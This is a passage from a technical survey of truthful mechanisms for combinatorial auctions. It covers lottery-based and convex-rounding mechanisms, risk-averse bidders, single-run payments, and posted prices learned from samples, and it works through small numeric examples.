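Lavi and Swamy give another way to see why their mechanism is truthful. Dividing every fractional solution by α gives a set that does not depend on the reports, and each member of this set corresponds to a lottery over actual allocations. The auctioneer picks the lottery with the highest expected welfare from this fixed set and charges VCG payments. Researchers call such mechanisms maximal in distributional range. The proof that VCG is truthful still works with expected welfare in place of welfare, so all such mechanisms are truthful in expectation. A designer can therefore look for other sets of lotteries in which the best one is easy to find.

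For identical units, lotteries can beat the approximation factor of 2 that limits polynomial-time deterministic maximal-in-range mechanisms. Dobzinski and Dughmi allow every split of the units but cancel each one with a small probability, which they choose so that the best lottery is easy to find. Their mechanism comes within a factor of 1 + ε of OPT in time polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε.

Dughmi and Roughgarden (2014), in *Black-Box Randomized Reductions in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, obtain the same ratio in a simpler way. With a small probability, their mechanism discards the chosen split and may instead give all the units to a random bidder as a bonus. The bonus is more likely when the quantities in the split are multiples of a high power of 2. For example, it is more likely for 1,000, which is divisible by 8, than for 1,001, which is odd. Unless a bidder values the extra unit noticeably,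 the larger chance of a bonus outweighs it, and the mechanism never has to consider 1,001. The number of quantities it has to consider for each bidder therefore grows with log m rather than m. Dughmi and Roughgarden report that Berthold Vöcking later achieved the same ratio with universal truthfulness.

Their main result covers many other problems. Suppose a council chooses among d projects with known costs and a fixed budget, and each resident has a private value for each project. Finding the best affordable set is a knapsack problem, so the standard scheme gets within 1 + ε of the optimum if the residents are honest. The mechanism gives the same guarantee and is truthful in expectation:

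1. For each project i, draw a number δᵢ uniformly between 0 and ε/d.
2. Attach a lottery to every affordable set. With probability 1 − ε, the council builds the set. With a probability equal to the sum of δᵢ over the projects in the set, it builds one project chosen at random from all d. Otherwise it builds nothing.
3. Choose the set whose lottery has the highest expected welfare.

If vᵢ is the residents' total value for project i and V is the sum of these totals over all projects, a set's lottery has an expected welfare of

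Σ [(1 − ε)vᵢ + δᵢ·V/d]

where the sum runs over the projects in the set. Finding the best lottery is therefore the same as solving the knapsack problem exactly after changing every project's value by a small random amount. If three projects are worth 60, 30 and 10 and ε is 0.1, the first project's value becomes 54 plus a random amount of up to 1.11. Exact solutions can take very long in the worst case, but random changes make such cases rare, and an exact algorithm then takes polynomial time on average.

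If the council added noise directly to the reported values, it would have to base the size of the noise on the reports, and residents might exploit this. The lotteries avoid the problem because their noise comes from a real chance of building a random project, so it scales with the values automatically. The council can also calculate each lottery's expected outcome exactly, so it can charge in proportion to the value received, which makes the mechanism individually rational in every outcome.

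Dughmi and Roughgarden's reduction works whenever such an approximation scheme exists, the mechanism makes a polynomial number of yes-or-no decisions, each participant's value is a sum over these decisions, and turning a yes into a no never makes a solution infeasible. However, *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) proves that no polynomial-time reduction can turn every algorithm into a mechanism that is maximal in distributional range while preserving the algorithm's expected welfare. This holds even when each bidder has one private number drawn from a known distribution.

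Lotteries do not remove the earlier obstacle to minimising cost with VCG payments. If the items in a feasible purchase cost 0, everything else costs 1, and no item can be left out, then the optimal cost is 0 and a mechanism with a finite ratio must choose that purchase with certainty. Every such purchase must therefore be among the outcomes the mechanism optimises over, so a finite ratio requires exact optimisation. Lavi and Swamy's method still works if the buyer may buy the same item several times, because the buyer then scales the fractional solution up instead of down.

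### Convex rounding

Lavi and Swamy's lottery must equal, in expectation, the fractional solution scaled down by a fixed factor, and few problems with restricted valuations allow this with a good ratio. Most approximation algorithms based on a linear program use looser random rounding, so the best fractional solution does not always give the best lottery. Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan (2014), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Rounding*, fix the rounding method first and then choose the fractional solution whose lottery has the highest expected welfare. The set of possible lotteries does not depend on the reports, so the mechanism is truthful in expectation. The difficulty is finding a rounding method for which this optimisation can be solved efficiently.

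The method works for sums of gross-substitutes valuations with non-negative weights. These include coverage valuations. For example, an advertiser may value a set of billboards by the number of people who pass at least one of them. Suppose a commuter passes billboards a and b, and the advertiser gets them independently with probabilities x and y. The chance of reaching the commuter is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). This is 1 if the advertiser gets one billboard for certain, but only 0.75 if x and y are both 1/2. Expected welfare therefore dips between local maxima, and a search can stop at one that is not the global maximum.

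Dughmi and colleagues instead give the advertiser the billboards with probabilities 1 − e⁻ˣ and 1 − e⁻ʸ. The chance of reaching the commuter is 1 − e^−(x+y), which is concave and so has no such dips. Dughmi and colleagues prove that expected welfare is concave for the whole class, so standard methods can find the best fractional solution.

The drawback is that some items stay unsold. Even if the fractional solution gives an item entirely to one bidder, that bidder receives it with probability only 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. For submodular bidders, keeping each item with this probability preserves at least 63% of a bundle's value on average. Since the mechanism could have started from the optimal allocation, its ratio is at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a better ratio for submodular bidders, even if they are honest.

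When the mechanism sells one item to two bidders who value it at 10 and 9, the best fractional solution gives them shares of about 0.55 and 0.45. They then win with probabilities of about 42% and 36%, and nobody wins 21% of the time. The expected welfare is about 7.5, compared with 10 in a second-price auction.

The payments are also weaker than Lavi and Swamy's. *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2011), an earlier version of the work, runs the lottery a second time without bidder i and charges i the difference between the others' values in the two runs. This gives the right payment on average. But in the example, if the first run leaves the item unsold and the second gives it to the bidder with value 9, the other bidder pays 9 and receives nothing. The 2011 paper leaves open whether the mechanism can be IR and avoid positive transfers in every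 outcome.

The mechanism's queries are also a problem, because they ask bidders for their expected value of a random bundle that contains each item with a given probability. A simple formula gives this value for coverage valuations that bidders list explicitly. In general, the auctioneer could estimate it by sampling bundles and asking value queries, but the errors would break exact truthfulness. *An approximately truthful-in-expectation mechanism for combinatorial auctions using value queries* (2011) presents a mechanism with an approximation ratio of almost e/(e − 1), in which honesty maximises expected utility only up to a factor of 1 − ε.

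The approach also works when items are not exclusive. Dughmi and colleagues reach the same ratio when a planner picks at most k of m public projects for everyone, by drawing k projects from a single probability distribution with repeats allowed. *Secondary Spectrum Auctions for Symmetric and Submodular Bidders* (2011) adapts convex rounding to radio channels that users can share if they do not interfere with each other.

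The rounding method does not cover all submodular valuations. Suppose a bidder values one item at 2 and three others at 1 each, with total value capped at 2. This valuation is submodular, but expected welfare under the rounding method is not concave, so the optimisation can again have local maxima that are not global. Later results show that no mechanism using polynomially many value queries can achieve a constant approximation ratio for general submodular bidders, even if it only has to be truthful in expectation.

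## What lotteries do to a bidder's utility and risk

Lavi and Swamy's lottery gives up some welfare and also changes which bidders benefit and how much each is sure to gain. In the example from the last section, three bidders want overlapping pairs of items, which they value at 4, 3 and 3, so only one of them can win. Exact VCG sells bidder 1 its pair for 3. The lottery gives each bidder a 1/3 chance of winning. Bidder 1 pays nothing if it wins, and either of the others pays 1 if it wins.

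| | Exact VCG | Lottery (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 4 | 3.33 |
| Bidder 1's utility | 1 | 1.33 |
| Bidder 2's utility | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bidder 3's utility | 0 | 0.67 |
| Revenue | 3 | 0.67 |

Welfare falls by 0.67, but revenue falls by 2.33, so the bidders together gain 1.67. VCG payments are lower when the auctioneer can sell halves, because each bidder's presence then reduces the others' welfare by less. Bidder 1's presence, for example, reduces it by 3 when pairs must be sold whole and by nothing when they can be split.

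A bidder's average utility can be lower under the lottery than under exact VCG. Bidder i's utility is OPT − OPT₋ᵢ under exact VCG and (LP − LP₋ᵢ)/α on average under the lottery, where LP₋ᵢ is the linear program's optimum without bidder i. If bidder 2's value were 8, bidder 2 would pay 4 after winning under either mechanism. Bidder 2 would gain 4 for certain under VCG but only 2.67 on average under the lottery, because nobody wins a third of the time.

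### Bidders who dislike risk

Honesty is the best strategy in the lottery only for bidders who care only about their expected gain. As the last section showed, bidder 2 can bid from 1 to 7 for a 1/3 chance of winning at a price of 1, or bid above 7 for a 2/3 chance of winning at a price of 4. If bidder 2's value is 6.5, an honest bid has an expected gain of 5.5/3 ≈ 1.83 and a bid above 7 has an expected gain of 2 × 2.5/3 ≈ 1.67, so a risk-neutral bidder is honest.

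Now suppose that bidder 2 is risk-averse, and that a gain of x is worth √x to them. The honest bid is worth √5.5/3 ≈ 0.78 and the overbid 2√2.5/3 ≈ 1.05, so they overbid. The same is true at any value between 5 and 7. At a value of 6.5, overbidding reduces expected welfare only from 4.50 to 4.33, but the proof of the mechanism's ratio relies on everyone bidding honestly.

A universally truthful mechanism avoids this problem. Suppose the auctioneer runs exact VCG with probability 2/3 and otherwise sells nothing. Bidder 2 again wins with probability 2/3 at a price of 4, but no bid improves the odds or the price. Truthful bidding is best whether VCG runs or nothing is sold, so it is best for any bidder who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

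*Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) points out that a mechanism that is only truthful in expectation can also give a bidder who has seen the coin tosses a reason to lie. If bidder 2 knew that the draw would make an honest bid lose and a bid above 7 win, overbidding would raise their gain from 0 to 2.50.

### Insuring the bidders

Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, show that the seller can remove the bidders' risk without changing the allocation rule. The seller works out the expected gain that a report implies, and after the draw sets a payment that leaves the bidder with exactly this gain:

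payment = vᵢ(Sᵢ) − E[vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ]

Here vᵢ is the reported valuation and pᵢ is the original payment. Bidder 2 has a value of 6.5. If they bid it honestly, their expected gain is 1.83, so they pay 4.67 if they win and receive 1.83 if they lose. If they bid 8 instead, the seller calculates an expected gain of 2.67, charges them 5.33 if they win and pays them 2.67 if they lose. Their true gain is then 1.17 with probability 2/3 and 2.67 with probability 1/3, which averages 1.67. Bidding honestly gives a certain gain of 1.83, so no risk-averse bidder would prefer bidding 8.

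The same argument works for every mechanism that is truthful in expectation. A bidder cannot raise their average gain by lying, and bidding truthfully makes that gain certain. The seller doesn't need to know how much each bidder dislikes risk. Dughmi and Peres assume only that a bidder's utility is a concave, non-decreasing function of value minus payment, which rules out bidders who enjoy gambling. Their result also covers BIC mechanisms, where part of the risk comes from bidders not knowing each other's values.

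The insurance moves the risk to the seller, who now pays losing bidders. If bidder 2's value is 8, the items stay unsold a third of the time and the seller pays out 2.67. The new mechanism is individually rational in every outcome, but it makes positive transfers.

The seller must also be able to calculate the expected gain. The seller can do this for Lavi and Swamy's lottery, but can only estimate the gain by sampling in the convex-rounding mechanism. The sampling error is small compared with the bidder's value for all the items, but it can be large compared with the gain of a bidder who expects to win almost nothing. An estimate with a small percentage error would be enough to make honest bidding approximately optimal.

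Dughmi and Peres conclude that robustness to risk aversion no longer justifies the study of universally truthful mechanisms. This is convincing only if the seller is willing to pay losers. They also raise the objection to their own result that the sum of values is not the right measure of welfare when bidders are risk-averse, so the allocation rule optimises the wrong objective.

### Payments from a single run

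Randomised payments can introduce risk even when the original allocation rule carries none. To find threshold payments, the auctioneer has to rerun the allocation rule with different bids, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a search engine that learns which adverts people click on cannot know how many clicks an advert would have received if its owner had bid less.

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, show that a single run is enough when each bidder has one private number and the allocation rule is monotone. The auctioneer chooses a small probability μ and proceeds as follows:

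1. Keep each bid unchanged with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise, multiply it by γ^(1/(1−μ)), where γ is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Run the allocation rule once on these bids.
3. Charge every winner their original bid. If step 1 lowered a winner's bid, also pay that winner a rebate of 1/μ times the original bid.

Suppose a seller offers an item to anyone who bids at least 6, and a bidder with a value of 10 bids honestly. With μ = 0.1, the bidder wins the item and pays the full 10 in 90% of cases. In 6.3% of cases, the mechanism lowers the bid below 6, and the bidder gets nothing and pays nothing. In the remaining 3.7%, the mechanism lowers the bid but the bidder still wins, and receives both the item and 90. The expected payment is 5.68 and the expected gain is 3.69, whereas at a fixed price of 6 the bidder would gain 4.

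The rebate replaces the integral in the truthful payment formula, which is the area under the winning-probability curve up to the bid. One random point on the curve gives an unbiased estimate of this area. The auctioneer takes the estimate only with probability μ, so the rebate must be 1/μ times as large. Lowering bids at random also changes the curve, and the exponent 1/(1−μ) corrects for this. It has the same effect as replacing the bid with a random lower number, treating that number as a new bid, and lowering it again with probability μ.

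A winner never pays more than their bid and a loser pays nothing, so the mechanism is IR in every outcome. If the allocation rule has a ratio of α, the mechanism has a ratio of

α / (1 − μ/(2 − μ))

The ratio is 5.6% worse with μ = 0.1 and 0.5% worse with μ = 0.01, but this reduction in μ raises the most that a winner can receive, net of their payment, from 9 to 99 times their bid. Wilkens and Sivan (2010) proved in *Single-Call Mechanisms* that no method that uses a single run and works for all monotone rules has a smaller variance or a smaller worst-case payment, relative to the bids, for the same loss of welfare.

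In their auctions for accurate predictions, Sadi and colleagues suggest reducing the variance of a payment by averaging it over N random draws. This divides its standard deviation by √N but requires N extra runs for each user whose payment is computed. Babaioff and colleagues describe an observation by Ilya Segal that two runs are enough for a simpler scheme. The auctioneer runs the rule once on the original bids, then uses a second run to estimate the payment of one randomly chosen bidder and scales it up.

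These payments depend heavily on the bidder being risk neutral. If the bidder in the example values a gain of x at √x, an honest bid is worth 0.37, because it usually leaves no gain, while a bid just over 6 is worth about 1.80. Dughmi and Peres's insurance would require the auctioneer to know the bidder's expected gain, which depends on the same curve that the auctioneer cannot compute.

### Losses that cancel out only on average

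Wilkens and Sivan also give a single-run method for rules that optimise over a fixed set of allocations or lotteries, but honest bidders can lose money under it. The auctioneer drops each bidder with a small probability γ and runs the rule on the rest. A bidder who stays in receives a payment equal to the others' total value, and a dropped bidder pays (1 − γ)/γ times that total. On average, these amounts equal the VCG payments.

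Suppose A values a single item at 10, B values it at 6, and γ is 0.1:

| Who stays in | Probability | Winner | A's payment | B's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 81% | A | 0 | −10 |
| A only | 9% | A | 0 | 90 |
| B only | 9% | B | 54 | 0 |
| Nobody | 1% | nobody | 0 | 0 |

B usually receives 10 for losing, but in 9% of cases pays 90 and gets nothing. B's expected gain is 0.54, so the mechanism is individually rational in expectation but not in every outcome. A bidder who is risk-averse or doesn't have 90 to spend would not take part.

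Charging in proportion to the value received, as Lavi and Swamy do, would restore IR in every outcome if the auctioneer knew each bidder's expected value and expected payment. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) uses this approach when a buyer with a limited budget purchases from sellers with private costs. The sellers never lose money, but the buyer stays within the budget only on average.

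### When the weaker kind of truthfulness achieves more

Universal truthfulness protects bidders from all these problems except the possibility of losing the draw, so a designer would use it whenever it achieved the same approximation ratio. Dobzinski and Dughmi proved that it sometimes does not. They considered a restricted sale of m identical units to two bidders, in which the seller must either sell nothing or sell all the units with at least one going to each bidder. Each extra unit always has some value to the bidder who receives it.

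Their proof uses m − 1 test sales. In sale k, bidder 1 needs k units and bidder 2 needs the other m − k. Each bidder values the units they need at 1 and fewer units at almost nothing, so the right split yields 2 and every other split yields about 1. The deterministic mechanisms from which a universally truthful one draws can be of three types:

- **Mechanisms that sometimes sell nothing.** If such a mechanism sells nothing for some pair of valuations, it also sells nothing whenever both bidders' values are low enough. Otherwise, a bidder who used to get nothing would get some units after their value for those units fell, which truthfulness forbids. Scaling down all the values in the test sales therefore makes these mechanisms useless.
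- **Mechanisms with at most two possible outcomes.** These find the right split in at most two of the test sales.
- **Affine maximisers.** An earlier theorem shows that every other mechanism is of this type. An affine maximiser needs communication at least proportional to the number of splits it can choose.

The draw can have a ratio below 2 by a fixed margin only if it includes an affine maximiser that finds the right split in a fixed share of the test sales. That maximiser must therefore choose among a number of splits proportional to m, which takes far too much communication when m is large.

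This argument does not apply to a lottery, because a lottery can cancel a sale with a small probability even when values are high. Dobzinski and Dughmi adapt their lottery for identical units to this sale, and its ratio can again be arbitrarily close to 1.

The separation depends on the restriction. For the ordinary sale of identical units, Vöcking (2019), in *A universally-truthful approximation scheme for multi-unit auctions*, gets within any fixed percentage of OPT in polynomial time. Each deterministic mechanism in his draw uses a separate affine maximiser to set each bidder's payment, and is not itself an affine maximiser. For general valuations over distinct items, Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, in *Truthful Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions*, match the √m ratio with universal truthfulness. Outside welfare maximisation, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful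 scheduling* (2026) finds that both kinds of truthfulness allow a ratio of about n/2 when n machines share a set of jobs and the aim is to finish the last one as early as possible.

Babaioff and colleagues call the restricted sale rather unnatural and offer online advertising as a more realistic case. An auctioneer shows one advert in each of T rounds and learns which ones people click on. According to Wilkens and Sivan, every universally truthful mechanism loses welfare of at least the order of T^(2/3) compared with always showing the best advert. With implicit payments, the loss falls to the order of √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the loss is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

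### Average welfare and the result of one draw

A randomised mechanism's approximation ratio describes its average welfare, and a single draw can do much worse. When the three bidders' values are 4, 3 and 3, every draw of the lottery yields at least 3. If bidder 2's value is 8 instead, a third of the draws yield nothing. Universal truthfulness does not prevent this, because a universally truthful mechanism that gives everything to a random bidder may pick one who has no use for the items.

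Drawing from the lottery several times and keeping the best result would break truthfulness, although an algorithm designer can do this with a randomised algorithm when participants are honest. Suppose the auctioneer drew twice and kept the allocation with the higher reported welfare. Bidder 2 would then win with probability 2/9 by bidding 3 honestly and with probability 5/9 by bidding 4.01, at a price of 1 either way.

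A seller who holds many independent auctions can rely on the average. In 900 sales with bidder 2's value at 8, about 300 would fail, with a standard deviation of about 14. A seller with a single sale may prefer a deterministic mechanism, whose ratio holds in every sale. But for general valuations, the best known deterministic ratio is much worse than the √m ratio of randomised mechanisms.

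## Posted prices learned from a random sample of bidders

Suppose the seller fixes a price for every item in advance. The bidders arrive one at a time, and each buys their favourite bundle of the remaining items at these prices. A bidder's choice affects neither the prices they face nor the items left for them, so buying their favourite bundle is best whatever the others do, which makes the sale DSIC. Bidders can also buy nothing and pay nothing, so the sale is IR. The seller never pays anyone, and the bidders don't have to be present at the same time or understand how the seller chose the prices.

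The welfare depends on the prices. To set them well, the seller needs some information about the bidders' values, either from known distributions or from the bidders themselves.

### Prices from known distributions

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, assume that the bidders' valuations are independent and that the seller knows the distribution of each. With one item, the seller sets the price at half of V, the expected highest value. Let π be the probability that the item sells. The average revenue is then π·V/2. Each bidder finds the item still available with probability at least 1 − π, and this does not depend on the bidder's own value, because only earlier bidders can have bought it. The bidder with the highest value would gain at least V − V/2 on average by buying, so the bidders' total surplus is at least (1 − π)·V/2. Welfare is revenue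 plus surplus:

welfare ≥ π·V/2 + (1 − π)·V/2 = V/2

The ratio is therefore 2, and no price does better in general. Suppose the first buyer has value 1 and the second has value 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the second buyer's value is 100 with probability 0.01. At a price below 1, the first buyer takes the item and welfare is 1. At a price above 1, only the second buyer might buy, and expected welfare is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. Expected OPT is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. Honest bidders would not help, because the seller has to decide about the first buyer before seeing the second. A second-price auction with both buyers present would achieve OPT, so the factor of 2 comes from selling in sequence, not from truthfulness.

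With several items and XOS bidders, the seller prices each item at half its expected contribution to OPT. A bidder's XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive functions, so one of them gives the exact value of the bundle that the bidder gets in the optimal allocation. An item's contribution is the value that this function assigns to it, so the contributions of all items add up to OPT.

Suppose bidder 1 values a at 6, b at 5 and both at 8. This valuation is the maximum of the additive functions (6, 2) and (3, 5). Bidder 2 wants only b and values it at 7 or 0 with equal probability. If bidder 2's value is 7, the optimal allocation splits the items, with a contributing 6 and b contributing 7. If it is 0, bidder 1 gets both items, with a contributing 6 and b contributing 2. The average contributions are 6 and 4.5, so the prices are half of these, 3 and 2.25. Bidder 1 gains 3 from buying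 a, and 2.75 from buying b or both items, so bidder 1 buys a. Bidder 2 buys b whenever they want it. Expected welfare is 9.5, compared with an expected OPT of 10.5 and the theorem's guarantee of 5.25.

The proof again adds revenue and surplus. Item j, at price pⱼ, brings in pⱼ times the probability that it sells. To bound the surplus, suppose each arriving bidder draws random valuations for all the rivals and finds their own bundle in the resulting optimal allocation. The bidder could buy whatever is left of this bundle, and XOS ensures that the remaining items keep at least their contributions. The real rivals determine what is left and the imaginary ones determine the bundle, so the two are independent. Summed over all bidders, item j therefore adds at least pⱼ (its expected contribution, 2pⱼ, minus its price) times the probability that it stays unsold. Bidders actually buy their favourite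 bundles, so their surplus is at least this large. Each item thus accounts for at least pⱼ of welfare, and the prices add up to half of expected OPT.

This guarantee holds for any order of arrival, even if an adversary picks each bidder after seeing the earlier ones' values. But it holds only on average, so the prices can do badly on unlikely profiles. Computing the prices exactly would also require the optimal allocation. Feldman and colleagues show that the seller can use an approximation algorithm instead and get half of that algorithm's welfare, which gives a ratio of about 3.16 for submodular bidders. The seller estimates the contributions by sampling, with a small additive error. For 100 items, 100 bidders whose values are at most 1, and an error of 0.1, their bound requires about 46 million samples per item.

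Item prices work poorly when items are complements. Suppose the first bidder wants any one of ten items and values it at 1, and the second wants all ten and values the set at 9.99. If any price is below 1, the first bidder buys an item and the second cannot get the full set. If every price is at least 1, the set costs at least 10 and the second bidder does not buy it. Welfare is at most 1 either way, even though the seller knows both values exactly. The seller could avoid this loss by selling all ten items as one bundle. Feldman and colleagues prove that when the bidders' complementarities involve at most k items at a time, suitable item prices achieve a ratio of at most 4k, and that item prices cannot in general avoid a loss proportional to k.

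### Learning from some of the bidders

A seller who does not know the distributions can question a random sample of bidders, use their answers to set prices, and sell to the others. The sampled bidders receive nothing, so they cannot gain by lying. The welfare guarantee fails if one bidder accounts for most of OPT. If that bidder is in the sample, they cannot buy. Otherwise, the seller cannot learn from the sample how much they would pay, and an earlier bidder may take the items they need. Mechanisms of this type therefore also try to sell all the items as one bundle.

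The mechanism by Dobzinski and colleagues that achieves a ratio of order √m for general valuations works this way. It uses the linear program from Lavi and Swamy's method, in which the seller may sell fractions of bundles. Vöcking (2012), in *Randomized Mechanism Design*, sets out the steps, for a small constant ε:

1. Put each bidder at random into the auction group (probability 1 − ε), the fixed-price group (ε/2) or the statistics group (ε/2).
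2. Find the linear program's optimum for the statistics group alone. Call it LPₛ.
3. Offer all the items as one bundle to the auction group in a second-price auction with a reserve price of LPₛ/√m.
4. If nobody meets the reserve, sell the items separately to the fixed-price group, one bidder at a time, at ε·LPₛ/(8m) each.

Let LP be the program's optimum for all bidders, which is at least OPT. If some bidder values the full set at LP/√m or more, they are in the auction group with probability 1 − ε. If they are, the auction sells the set to someone who values it at LP/√m or more, because the reserve is at most LP/√m.

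If no bidder has such a high value, then with high probability the statistics group and the fixed-price group each have at least an ε/4 share of LP. A successful auction then yields at least the reserve, which is within a constant factor of LP/√m. If the auction fails, the guarantee depends on the item price. This price is low enough that bundles worth less than their price make up at most half of the fixed-price group's optimum. It is also high enough that the revenue from each sale is within a factor of order √m of the value the sale blocks. Selling an item to a bidder rules out that bidder's other bundles and everyone else's bundles that contain the item. In the fractional solution, each of these two sets of bundles is worth at most LP/√m, because the fractions in it add up to at most 1 and no bundle is worth more than LP/√m. So each sale blocks at most 2LP/√m and brings in at least ε²·LP/(32m).

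No bidder's report affects their own price under any random split, so the mechanism is universally truthful. But bidders in the statistics group gain nothing by being honest, and the welfare guarantee depends on their answers. The constants are also large. The approximation ratio grows with 1/ε³, and the probability bound for the case without a dominant bidder is 1 − 16/(ε√m). With ε = 1/2, this bound is positive only when there are more than 1,024 items.

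### The ratios for XOS and submodular bidders

Much better approximation ratios are possible when valuations have no complements. Dobzinski and colleagues first achieved log² m for a class of valuations that includes all submodular ones. A 2007 mechanism improved this to log m·loglog m, and Krysta and Vöcking reached log m in 2012. Dobzinski (2016), in *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, achieved √log m. Assadi and Singla (2019), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, lowered the ratio to (loglog m)³. Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla improved it to (loglog m)² in 2021, and Rubinstein and Singla reached loglog m in October 2026. All these mechanisms are universally truthful.

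| Year | Ratio, up to a constant factor | Size for a million items |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | log² m | 400 |
| 2007 | log m·loglog m | 86 |
| 2012 | log m | 20 |
| 2016 | √log m | 4.5 |
| 2019 | (loglog m)³ | 80 |
| 2021 | (loglog m)² | 19 |
| 2026 | loglog m | 4.3 |

The last column ignores constants and uses logarithms to base 2. With these conventions, the 2019 ratio is better than √log m only when the number of items has more than a hundred million digits, and the 2021 ratio only when it has about 20,000 digits. The 2026 ratio is better from 65,536 items.

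Krysta and Vöcking's mechanism adjusts prices during the sale, as bidders arrive in random order. The seller has a lower bound L on OPT, chosen so that at most one bidder has a value above L. Every item starts at L/(4m), and its price doubles each time a bidder chooses it. After log(4m) doublings, the price is L, and at most one bidder might still pay it, so at most log(4m) + 2 bidders choose any given item. If every bidder could have the items they chose, welfare would be at least 3/8 of OPT.

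Since there is only one copy of each item, the seller hands over each chosen bundle only with probability q = 1/(2·log(4m) + 4), but doubles the prices either way. Each item is then available with probability at least 1/2 when the next bidder arrives. Prices depend only on earlier bidders, so truthful bidding remains the best strategy, and expected welfare is at least q/8 of OPT. With 1,000 items, this is OPT/224, while the much simpler deterministic mechanism that sells either all items to one bidder or one item to each guarantees OPT/63. The pricing mechanism's proven guarantee is better only above roughly 22,000 items, even if the seller has a suitable L from the start.

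### Prices at which each item sells half the time

The prices of Feldman and colleagues depend on averages, which rare events can dominate. If an item is worth 1 except for a one-in-a-million chance that it is worth a million, its average value is about 2. A seller with 1,000 samples will almost certainly estimate it at 1. Rubinstein and Singla instead build on an older idea for a single item, which is to choose the price p at which the item sells with probability 1/2. The proof from revenue and surplus then gives

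welfare ≥ p/2 + (V − p)/2 = V/2

The price cancels out, so the seller never needs to know V and only has to count how often the item sells.

With several items, whether one sells also depends on the prices of the others. Dütting, Kesselheim and three colleagues proved in 2024 that, when bidders have XOS valuations, prices exist at which every item sells with probability exactly 1/2, and that the seller can learn them from polynomially many samples. The existence proof treats the items as players in a game, in which an item raises its price if it sells too often and lowers it if it sells too rarely. The desired prices are an equilibrium of this game, but their method takes exponential time to find it.

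Rubinstein and Singla weaken the requirement. Suppose an item's expected contribution to OPT is 10, its price is p and it sells with probability q. Revenue and surplus together then account for at least q·p + (1 − q)·(10 − p) of welfare:

| | Sells 10% of the time | Sells 50% | Sells 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 2 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Price 9 | 1.8 | 5 | 8.2 |

At 50%, both prices reach the required 5. Missing 50% is harmful only if the item sells too often at a low price or too rarely at a high one. The seller can therefore choose prices at random from a suitable distribution, as long as it avoids this one pattern. The distribution is easier to learn than a single list of exact prices:

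1. Use a few samples to find a range of plausible prices, and divide it into steps of a constant percentage. The number of steps is of order log m.
2. Give each item its own learning algorithm, which holds a probability for each price step.
3. In each round, take one sample of all the bidders' valuations, draw prices for the other items, and simulate the sale. Raising an item's price never makes it sell when it otherwise would not, so each item has a critical price below which it sells. One simulated market therefore shows what would have happened at every price step.
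4. Score each price by its distance in steps from the critical price, and update the probabilities to keep regret low.
5. After the last round, pick one round at random, draw each item's price from its probabilities in that round, and offer these prices to the real bidders.

Regret measures how much better an algorithm would have done by following some alternative rule. Here, each alternative rule raises every price below some cutoff by one step and lowers every price above it by one step. If low prices sold too often and high prices too rarely, one of these rules would have done much better, so low regret rules out this pattern. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, and there are about log m rules, so about loglog m samples are enough. The mechanism also multiplies every price by a small random factor, because otherwise an item might always sell at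 one step and never at the next.

The mechanism is universally truthful and achieves a ratio of 2 + ε for XOS bidders. It runs in polynomial time and uses on the order of (1/ε²)·log(log m/ε) samples of each bidder's valuation. The ratio is essentially the best possible, by the example with one item and two buyers. The prices of Feldman and colleagues work for any order of arrival, but here the seller must know the order in advance to simulate the sale.

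Without samples, the seller learns prices from the bidders themselves. They arrive in random order, and the seller uses the first half only to learn the scale of values, from the highest value any of them has for the full set. The seller divides the remaining bidders into equal blocks, with the number of blocks on the order of log log m. The first few blocks are training rounds, each replacing one sample, and the seller ignores the blocks between them and the last one. The last block buys at prices the seller drew in a randomly chosen training round, and everyone else gets nothing. Since the last block contains only a fraction of order 1/log log m of the bidders, expected welfare falls by about the same factor. To reach a constant ratio with this design, the seller would have to learn good prices from a constant number of blocks.

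With some fixed probability, the mechanism instead sells the full set as one bundle, which covers the case of a dominant bidder. It records the values of some bidders without selling to them, then offers the set to the rest at the highest recorded value. Rubinstein and Singla also obtain a ratio of order loglog m when bidders arrive in a fixed order and the seller has a single sample from each bidder's distribution.

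### Subadditive bidders

The proof for XOS bidders relies on each item keeping its contribution when other items in the bundle are gone, which subadditive valuations do not guarantee. The bidder from the first section, for example, values any one or two of three items at 1 and all three at 2. If the contributions in a smaller bundle cannot add up to more than its value, each pair contributes at most 1, so all three items contribute at most 1.5. In larger examples, the gap between a bundle's value and its total contributions can grow with log m, so the XOS prices alone give subadditive bidders only a ratio of order log m.

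*Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (MacRury, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) summarises other known results. Without distributions, the best known truthful mechanism has a ratio of order (loglog m)³. With known distributions, fixed item prices achieve a ratio of loglog m, and it is open whether any item prices achieve a constant ratio.

A constant approximation ratio is possible when the seller allocates the items directly as each bidder's valuation becomes known. Correa and Cristi proved in 2023 that an allocation rule with a ratio of 6 exists, and MacRury and colleagues give one that runs in expected polynomial time with a ratio of 6 + ε. The seller draws a tentative bundle for each arriving bidder from the solution of a linear program and gives every item in it a random score. The bidder gets the available items whose scores exceed thresholds that the seller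 drew beforehand in the same way.

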